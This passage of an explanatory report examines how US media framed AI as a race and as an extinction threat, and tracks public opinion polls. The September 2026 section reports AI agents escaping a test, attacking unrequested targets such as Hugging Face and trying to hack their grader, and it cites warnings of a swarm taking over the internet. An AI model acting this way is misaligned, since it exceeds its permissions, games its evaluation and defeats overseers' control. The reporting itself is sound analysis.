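| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

At least one of the frames appeared in 3,207 articles, or 2.6% of those that mentioned AI. (The occurrences add up to 3,540 because an article with two frames counts twice.) In 2020, Competition appeared 728 times, almost as often as the other three frames combined (734), so the race dominated this group of four. But the researchers chose the group, and just over 1% of that year's AI articles used the Competition frame. Most articles had no frame that the researchers could identify. Many were financial reports, advertised a product that contained AI, or mentioned AI only in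 passing.

The figures for Killer Robots also partly measure alarm, because the search terms for that frame included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, American outlets used the race frame more than seven times as often as Killer Robots, though they seldom used either.

### Why the share peaked in 2015

The share of AI articles that mention a race can fall while their number rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of the 2,000 AI articles published in some early year mention a race, which is 2.5%. The published figures for 2020 imply about 56,000 AI articles that year, of which 728, or 1.3%, used the Competition frame. The number of race articles would then have grown nearly fifteenfold while their share almost halved. Something like this must have happened, because about 45% of all the AI articles in the nine-year collection date from 2020.

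Some of that growth may reflect changes in the LexisNexis database, where a few outlets appear only in 2020. Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for such changes, but they report that excluding those outlets would not alter their main conclusions.

Killer Robots and World Without Work peaked in the same year, though they have little to do with rivalry between countries or with each other. The peak in race coverage therefore does not show that journalists were most worried about rivalry then. A simpler explanation is that an article about AI in 2015 was still likely to discuss what the technology would mean for the world, while by 2020 it was more likely to be about quarterly earnings or a new product feature. Campaigners against autonomous weapons were also warning of an AI arms race in 2015, so some of the articles behind the peak may have been opposing one.

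The Competition share fell after 2015 and then levelled out. Imbrie and colleagues nevertheless describe a convergence, in which outlets for general readers adopted the Competition frame after specialist foreign policy publications had begun to move away from it. The totals for individual outlets fit this poorly. *The New York Times* used Killer Robots (121 times) more than Competition (105), and so did *Slate*. Fox News and CNN International both used World Without Work most. These totals cover all nine years, so a convergence towards the end might not show in them. But the idea that general audiences picked up the frame from specialists is a guess.

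### What the search rule catches and misses

To find the Competition frame, software looked for a mention of AI within 20 characters of a word or phrase such as "arms race", "battle", "competition", "conflict", "rivalry" or "Sputnik". Twenty characters is about three or four short words. Suppose that four newspapers print these sentences, the first two of them about Northgate, the invented company from earlier:

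> Northgate's AI beats the competition on price.

> Northgate is sponsoring an AI competition for schools.

> Washington and Beijing are in a battle over who will build the most powerful artificial intelligence.

> China's leaders are determined to master artificial intelligence before the Americans do.

Under the rule as described, the first two sentences count, although one is about prices and the other is about a school event. The last two don't count, because the third uses a listed word too far from "artificial intelligence" and the fourth describes a race between states without using any listed word.

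Even a correct match may have nothing to do with China. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's 2024 guide for reporters, *Jockeying for attention*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* headline about how Apple "fell behind in the AI arms race". The phrase fits the rule, but the rivals are other technology companies. Much of what CSET counted also seems to concern rivalry between companies. Companies made up about 56% of the organisations named in connection with the Competition frame, American government bodies 17% and foreign governments 1.4%. Google was named most often. An article about China may mention Google too, so these percentages don't show how many of the 1,702 occurrences concern rivalry between states. Imbrie and colleagues suggest separating the two kinds of rivalry in future work.

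The rule also does not distinguish between articles that promote the race and articles that question it, although the first study did. The second study's example of the frame is a CBS News story saying that tensions between the United States and China are "stoking the narrative" of an AI arms race. Readers can easily take that sentence as a criticism.

Comparisons between the frames also depend on the word lists. Competition's list includes everyday words such as "battle" and "conflict", which count only if they appear close to a mention of AI. The other lists rely more on unusual phrases, such as "global useless class" or "Martens Clause" (a provision in the laws of war), which count anywhere in the article. World Without Work might have scored higher if its list had included more ordinary words about losing a job. Competition would probably still lead after some changes of this kind, because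 its lead is large, but nobody seems to have tried them.

### Press releases, missed articles and a better denominator

The largest source of the Competition frame was PR Newswire, a service that distributes press releases. It supplied 380 of the 1,702 occurrences, more than three times as many as *The New York Times*. Together with PRWeb and Business Wire, two similar services, it supplied 30% of the total, so much of what the study counted as media coverage was written by companies about themselves.

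One might expect the press releases to have made the race look more common than it was in the news. They had the opposite effect on its share, because the three services also supplied about 43% of all the articles that mentioned AI, and very few of those mentioned a race. Without the three services, the Competition share for the whole period rises from 1.4% to about 1.7%. The race remains the most common of the four frames. Judging from rounded figures, it appeared in roughly 3% of the AI articles in *Forbes* and *The New York Times*, compared with about 1% of those on PR Newswire. (The collection did not include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*, which LexisNexis did not cover.)

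The search also missed more than the study suggests. Imbrie and colleagues read 250 AI articles to see whether the software had overlooked any frames, and found six such cases, or 2.4%. At that rate, the software would have missed frames in about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles where it found none, nearly as many articles as it identified as having one. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the software's matches were surely false, but the true share of articles with a race frame could easily be double the published one.

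A third problem is that many of the 125,567 articles in the denominator only mention AI. It makes more sense to ask how often the race appears in articles that are about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* gives a rough idea of the difference. Its search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles, but only 8,924 of them, or 19%, had AI as a central topic. If the same proportion held in CSET's collection, and if every race article was about AI, the race frame would appear in about 7% of AI stories. Doubling the number of race articles to allow for the misses gives about 14%.

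This estimate rests on generous assumptions and combines collections of articles from different outlets and years. Even so, it suggests that only about one AI story in seven describes a race. Nguyen and Hekman used a different method and found a small group of articles on China and AI competition, which also suggests that the race is a minor part of AI coverage.

### After 2020

No later study appears to have repeated CSET's count, so there are no comparable figures for the period that includes the American chip restrictions, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Several other studies mention the race, but none measures how often the news describes AI as one.

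The closest study is *The Many Morals of AI*, which covers articles published in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, summarized the lesson of each article in two or three keywords. "Competitiveness" was less typical of North American stories than of stories from the other three regions, as were "progress", "prosperity" and "cooperation".

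This result is the opposite of what we would expect if American journalists were unusually preoccupied with winning, but "competitiveness" is a poor substitute for the race frame. A story about how Indian software firms can attract customters might be given that keyword, while one warning that China will overtake the United States might be given "vigilance" or "security". The comparison with China is also awkward because Chinese outlets that publish in English write partly for foreigners. Lupano, writing about Chinese soft power, links the growing reach of the country's news media abroad to the Communist Party's stated aim to "counter Western narratives".

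*Method, Mind, and Morality* identifies three main debates about AI in newspapers, social media posts and interviews with AI professionals from 2018 to 2024. They concern how developers build AI, what kind of mind people think it has, and how people should use it, especially whether to slow down or speed up. The contest with China isn't one of the three, though it could easily come up in the third as a reason to speed up.

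### DeepSeek in January 2025

If the race ever dominated news about AI, it was probably in the last week of January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. Parkin (2025), in *Media Insights*, reported about 70,000 mentions of DeepSeek worldwide early that week, including nearly 20,000 in the United States. His figures come from Agility PR Solutions, a company that monitors media for public relations firms. The size of the surge is probably right, but the details are less reliable. More than 63,000 of the mentions supposedly fell on Sunday 26 January, the day before the crash in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares, which was a large part of the story.

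According to Parkin, American coverage of DeepSeek's release often expressed alarm about a threat to the country's technological lead and dwelt on falling share prices, and several outlets called the release a "Sputnik moment". Chinese coverage treated it as a national success and focused more on DeepSeek's low costs and its decision to let others download the model. CJR, the journalism review published at Columbia University, similarly wrote that much of the coverage it had seen viewed the release through "a geopolitical lens". Neither source counted how many articles framed the release this way.

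The available numbers are about companies. OpenAI appeared in 35% of the DeepSeek stories, Nvidia in 25% and Meta in 19%. Parkin lists the five main themes as disruption of the industry, technical efficiency, financial markets, open access and risks, and describes the tone as largely positive. Rivalry between the United States and China evidently ran through some of these themes, but a reader could also have followed the episode as a story about a cheap product and frightened investors.

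CSET's rule would have registered an enormous peak that week, inflated by one remark from the investor Marc Andreessen. He called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment", which puts "AI" next to one of the listed words, so every article that quoted him would have counted. If one in ten of the American mentions quoted him, that would make nearly 2,000 occurrences, more than CSET found in nine years. The peak would also show nothing about the following month, when the same outlets may have gone back to writing about earnings and chatbots.

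### Whether the race now dominates

Without a series that continues past 2020, there is no direct evidence that the race has come to dominate AI coverage. The claim could still be true, but it is hard to believe literally because the Competition share was so low in 2020. To fill half of all AI articles, it would have had to grow almost fortyfold since then. Even a tenfold increase would bring it to only 13%.

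A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. When journalists put AI in a political frame, they may choose the race most often, as they did among CSET's four frames in 2020. Governments have since given them many more reasons to do so. But journalists have also had more reason to use other frames. ChatGPT made job losses a much more immediate subject, for example, and CSET's four frames don't cover data centres, deepfakes or children's use of chatbots.

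RJI's guide states that news reports "often" present AI as a race between companies or nations, and examples are easy to find in the headlines. It compares these stories with election coverage that reports who is ahead and neglects what the candidates would do, and argues that this focus pushes aside the effects of AI on workers, the environment and safety. An article can push those effects aside with only one paragraph about China, or none if the race is between Google and OpenAI. A new count would have to separate races between companies from races between nations and record whether the race is the main point of the story or a passing phrase.

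## Three waves of alarm: 2014–15, 2023 and September 2026

Fear that AI could end humanity has been major news three times, in 2014–15, 2023 and September 2026. No count of articles covers all three episodes, so they have to be compared by what people said and did at the time.

| | 2014–15 | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Famous outsiders, mainly Hawking and Musk | AI scientists, joined by company heads | A departing Anthropic researcher, then company heads |
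| What set it off | A book and some interviews | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | AI agents that broke into real computer systems |
| How it spread | Newspapers and open letters | Open letters, front pages, magazine covers | Posts on X, then television and Congress |
| Who answered | Other AI researchers | Critics of present-day AI harms, then governments | The president, with an argument about China |
| What remained | Research grants, UN talks, OpenAI | Safety institutes, voluntary commitments | A voluntary accord, a planned hotline with China |

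### 2014–15: famous outsiders

The first wave began with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine much cleverer than themselves. Elon Musk, then known for electric cars and rockets, recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that AI developers were "summoning the demon". In December, when the BBC asked Stephen Hawking about the software that helped him to speak, he said that full AI could end the human race.

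The Future of Life Institute's letter of January 2015 was much milder than some of the headlines about it. Its signatories, who included many leading AI researchers, wanted more research into making AI reliable and beneficial, and the letter did not mention extinction. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research that month. In July the institute published another letter, against autonomous weapons. Hawking, Musk and more than a thousand AI researchers signed it. They mainly feared an arms race that would make such weapons as cheap and common as assault rifles.

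Newspapers often used the robot from the *Terminator* films to illustrate two separate problems: a machine that escapes everyone's control and a weapon that works as its owner intends. CSET's Killer Robots frame also combined the two, so its peak in 2015 can't show which fear journalists had in mind.

Most replies came from inside the field. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. Governments took little notice, except on weapons, which they discussed at the United Nations for a decade without agreeing on a treaty.

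Musk's money paid for most of the 37 research projects that the institute funded that summer. The first wave's most important legacy was OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others founded in December 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit. Dario Amodei worked there before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. The alarm of 2014–15 therefore helped create the two companies at the centre of the 2026 alarm.

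### 2023: scientists and magazine covers

The pause letter appeared in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT and about a week after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. It asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Musk, who had registered his own AI company before the letter appeared. Some early signatures were forged, including one in the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping. No leading laboratory paused. Altman, by then head of OpenAI, thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

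On 1 May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told *The New York Times* that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. He no longer believed that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. Hinton was harder to dismiss than Hawking because he had helped invent the technology and had given up his job to criticise it.

At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it. Signing committed them to very little, because a global priority could mean anything from a treaty to a research budget.

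Editors had good reason to feature these warnings prominently, because they drew readers. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a journalist at *The Guardian* reported that its piece on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its piece on best cases. An essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared. In June, *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted. Freethink also cites an analysis of British coverage from early 2023 in which only 13% of headlines were about positive uses of AI. That fits the suspicion that headlines were darker than the articles below them, though the rest would also include headlines about more ordinary problems, such as students cheating.

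Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from people who were also worried about AI. Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors objected that it dwelt on a hypothetical future and ignored the harm that AI companies were already doing to workers and to people whose data they took. Governments responded far more than they had in 2015. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI oversight. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risk at a summit in Britain. The British and American governments also set up institutes to test advanced models.

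### How far alarm receded in 2024 and 2025

Amodei and Freethink hold opposite views of the alarm, but both say it faded. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI "doomerism" had peaked between 2023 and 2024 and that people had since talked more about opportunity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He regretted this because he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. Freethink, whose article accuses journalists of helping to spread a panic, also describes a shift from threat to opportunity, though neither source used counts to measure the change.

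Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025 and six months later issued a plan to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The AI Safety Summit of 2023 also became the AI Action Summit in Paris and then the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

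This is good evidence that governments had become less interested in the subject, but it is weaker evidence about journalists and doesn't show what the public thought. Campaigners were still active in October 2025, when Hinton, Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Freethink reports that campaigners also moved from "human extinction" to phrases about national security and "catastrophic dual-use", so a count of articles that mention extinction could fall even if the warnings continued.

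Axios' *Behind the Curtain* offers the best support for the idea that alarm gave way to a more diffuse pessimism. It said that, until September 2026, much of the backlash had been about "tangible costs" such as lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. This is plausible, but it is one sentence by journalists who wanted a contrast with that week's news.

### September 2026, day by day

The third wave had been building all summer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, one after the other, that their models had escaped from a test and got into real computer systems without permission, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In the worse case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. In July, 1,134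 employees of AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter arguing that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in a blog post by Reece, 2026).

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies, but only four months at Anthropic, where Axios described him as a low-level employee. The story became much bigger when a more senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at more than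 10%.

**Wednesday 9 September.** Coxon's warning had drawn 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, according to Axios, though fewer people saw it because one person can account for several views. Members of Congress reacted within hours. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had been among the loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails.

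On Thursday 10 September, news emerged that Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, were working on an AI safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Trump was already dismissing the fear of extinction that day and speaking of America's lead over China, before any company head had asked for a slowdown, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

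**Saturday 12 September.** Amodei (2026) made the request in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to help build its next generation, so progress had sped up sharply since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a badly behaved swarm might do. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

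Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. He said he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them during a slowdown would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria".

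Altman and Musk agreed the same day, and Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also gave their support. Altman said he would match the commitment on evaluators and delay OpenAI's initial public offering until at least 2027.

On Sunday 13 September, reporters asked Trump about the proposal at his golf resort in Ireland. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen. He also said that winning would help to deal with the risks, which presents victory as a remedy for the dangers of AI as well as those posed by China.

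The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, took a softer line. He wanted "some guardrails" but told CNN that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Coxon also went on television that day and argued that the United States and China should slow down together.

On Monday 14 September, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference. "It's a hoax," the president told the audience. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world."

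### What came of it

Congress did nothing before the elections in November. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that the Republican senator John Kennedy was seeking quick passage of a bill to require an AI "kill switch" under the companies' control. He thought that passing any other AI bill before the elections "would be impossible". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had also stalled by 29 September. Three weeks after a warning of human extinction, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was one to limit the effect of AI on household electricity costs, which News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called "relatively toothless".

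The meeting between Trump and Xi in late September produced slightly more. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The deal shows that the idea that "whoever wins AI wins" still left room for some cooperation. But within a week Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

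On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

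AI did feature in the midterm campaign, though largely because of its everyday harms. Candidates of both parties were already distancing themselves from data centres. Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI issues including safety, child protection and job losses. Sanders later said AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, and respondents to the surveys described earlier ranked AI well below the cost of living.

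The new Congress may be more willing to legislate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for "heavy-handed" regulation among members of Congress but expects any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely.

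### What was new in 2026

In September 2026, the heads of rival companies publicly asked for limits on their own work for the first time. Amodei and Altman had each rejected or criticised the pause proposed in 2023. Warnings from inside the companies were only partly new, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 extinction statement, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had lost staff over safety before Coxon left.

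The 2026 warnings also had more evidence behind them. Bostrom had offered an argument, and the signatories of 2023 were extrapolating from a chatbot. This time people could point to systems that had attacked computers nobody told them to attack, and two of the companies responsible had announced the incidents themselves. Many people accept that those incidents happened and still doubt that they lead to extinction. But the warnings are harder to dismiss now that a smaller version of what they describe has happened.

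Public feeling about AI was also worse. Axios reported that before Coxon posted anything, AI companies were worried that people disliked AI and despised data centres. A homeowner fighting a data centre can use an extinction warning without quite believing it, so the size of the September reaction and polls from the following weeks are poor measures of how many people were newly afraid.

None of this produced a stronger official response. The warnings of 2023 were vaguer and had less evidence behind them, yet within seven months they helped bring about an executive order, an international declaration and two new public institutes. In 2026 the American government produced a one-page accord and a promise of talks. This suggests that who holds power matters more than the quality of the warning, though with only two cases we can't be sure.

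### Marketing, belief or a well-funded community

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about the end of the world to make their products sound powerful. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "it is called 'existential risk'". He points out that a resignation, a report on criminal misuse of Anthropic's AI and an essay by its chief executive all came within days of each other, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

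Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and his resignation in protest is better evidence than the denial. A senior colleague also confirmed that the company has no plan. Both would be unusual in an advertising campaign. Altman's delay of his share sale also looks costly, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence either way because lawyers list even remote dangers in such documents to protect the company from lawsuits.

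Other writers have tried to settle the question by judging Amodei's character. saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge of self-interest ("I don't buy it") and sees someone who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers a more useful criticism because he accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. He thinks that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, whose rivals would have to adopt practices it already has, and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

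Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited in by an AI company has no such backing, and if she earns a fifth of what the engineers she works beside are paid, she will sooner or later apply to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its compliant auditor, Arthur Andersen. Amodei had called on governments to make evaluators compulsory for other companies, and his November essay includes them in the proposed law. That answers part of the objection, but evaluators would still need an independent source of pay.

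Trump and Sacks made inconsistent charges of self-interest. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin them, that is a reason to think their call for regulation is sincere. Sacks suspected the reverse, that the rules would protect established companies from newer rivals. He also argued that the companies feared "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. In doing so, he conceded that such an attack is a serious possibility, which was a large part of Amodei's case.

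Another criticism is that the alarm comes from a small, rich community. Freethink traces it to two overlapping movements, the rationalists, who gathered around the online forum LessWrong, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it does most good. The article attributes the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI to three billionaires, one of them since convicted of fraud. It adds that the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letters, received more than half a billion dollars from one cryptocurrency donation in 2021. It also criticises journalists who quote the warnings for rarely mentioning any of this.

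The warnings do have funding behind them, and reporters should mention it. But funding can only explain why a warning reached so many people, and a well-funded warning may still be correct. Freethink says of the scenarios that "the validity of the claims hardly matters", which is an odd position for an article about the quality of journalism. Its advice to ask who is warning and who pays them is sensible, but it applies equally to people who dismiss the danger, such as Huang, whose company sells AI chips.

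The two charges also conflict, because executives who use extinction as a sales pitch presumably don't believe in it, while those who got the idea from a fervent community believe in it too much. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting that its ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Some of these leaders held these views before they had anything to sell, so they are unlikely to have invented the fear for marketing, though they may have found it convenient since.

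### Why the companies did not simply stop

Sacks had a simpler response to Altman and Amodei, telling them to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories, but would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He also told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Critics of the industry who agree with Sacks on little else have made the same argument.

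The usual answer is that one company achieves little by slowing down on its own. Suppose Northgate and a rival company each suspect that their next model could be dangerous. If both spend six more months on testing, both models are safer and neither company falls behind. If only Northgate waits, the rival takes its customers and some of its engineers, and still releases a potentially dangerous model on schedule. So both keep going, although each would gladly accept a pause that also bound the other.

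Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Such an agreement is difficult because American antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could easily end up discussing prices.

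Sacks is partly right. A company can admit outside evaluators, delay a share sale or hold back a model without anyone's permission, and each of the two companies did at least one of these things. A company that is ahead can also slow down by as much as its lead without falling behind, and according to Karpf, Anthropic was ahead. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead many times, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot know how close it is to that conclusion.

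An agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Coxon thought that mutual slowing "should be easy" if people in China reached the same conclusions about the danger. Amodei is less hopeful. He wants to negotiate with China while keeping the restrictions on chip exports, and he calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead, so they disagree less about China than that weekend's headlines suggested. But Amodei thinks the country can slow down and keep its lead, while Trump thinks any slowdown would help China.

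## Opinion polls: from rising concern to diffuse pessimism

Americans were already uneasy about AI when Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Their unease rose most in 2023, three years earlier, and one of the best measures of it has hardly changed since. Other measures worsened in 2025 and 2026, often over everyday matters such as jobs and schools. This looks more like diffuse pessimism than alarm, though in October 2026 a third of Americans still saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction.

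### The jump of 2023

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the results up to June 2026.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
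| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between the second and third surveys. Pew carried out the 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next one around the start of August 2023. In less than eight months, the concerned share grew by 14 points. Over the next three years it stayed between 50% and 52%. (Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but that can't explain a jump that came after 2022.)

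Those eight months included the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction, so the series doesn't show whether people were reacting to the warnings or to the product. The polling company Ipsos found a sudden shift in its 32-country survey at about the same time, and little change afterwards. The Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* links that shift to ChatGPT. This slightly favours the product as the explanation, since an open letter from American scientists probably mattered less in Indonesia than in the United States.

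Public concern about AI fell by only two points on Pew's measure in 2024 and 2025, when governments lost interest in extinction risk. This suggests that concern did not simply follow the alarm.

The total stayed flat, but concern changed a lot within age groups. Adults under 30 used to be the least worried group, but the share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47% over the same period. In 2021, a quarter of adults under 30 were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% in 2026.

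### Other trends after 2023

Three other pollsters recorded larger changes in opinion. In YouGov's polling, negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in the three years to May 2026, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*.

Gallup (2026), in a yearly survey with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The fall is the best evidence that the public relaxed a little while the alarm was out of the news. But the widely reported souring of opinion in 2026 only brought the figure back to about its 2023 level. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* adds that nearly half of adults under 30 now see more harm than good.

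Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over the same period, the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34% and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so on balance more of the new pessimists came from the undecided than from the optimists.

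Differences in the pollsters' questions may explain why Pew's line is flat while these trends are not. Pew's question measures a balance of feelings, whereas Gallup and Quinnipiac ask about harm and good. Someone could have felt uneasy since 2023 but decided only in 2025 that AI would eliminate jobs. Pew's own results fit this explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, general concern rose by one point, but the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%.

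### How a middle answer changes the figures

Headline poll numbers vary a great deal, partly because surveys offer different answer options. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026 for Our World in Data, and four of them show this effect clearly.

| Survey | What it asked | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
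| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

The positive share is 9% in both surveys that offered a middle answer, and 34% and 42% in the two that did not. The negative share varies less. If Pew's respondents had been asked the Ipsos question and their totals had matched those of Ipsos, the negative share would have been 5 points higher and the positive share 33 points higher. Most of those who told Pew that they felt both equally would therefore have called AI good for society.

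The polls asked different questions in different months, so the sum is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that people in the middle mostly lean towards approval, and that Pew's ratio of more than five negative answers to each positive one overstates public hostility.

In all five surveys, including one from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. When surveys offer no middle answer, many more people express mild approval, but not enough to outnumber those with negative views. Strong opinions are also much more often negative than positive. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

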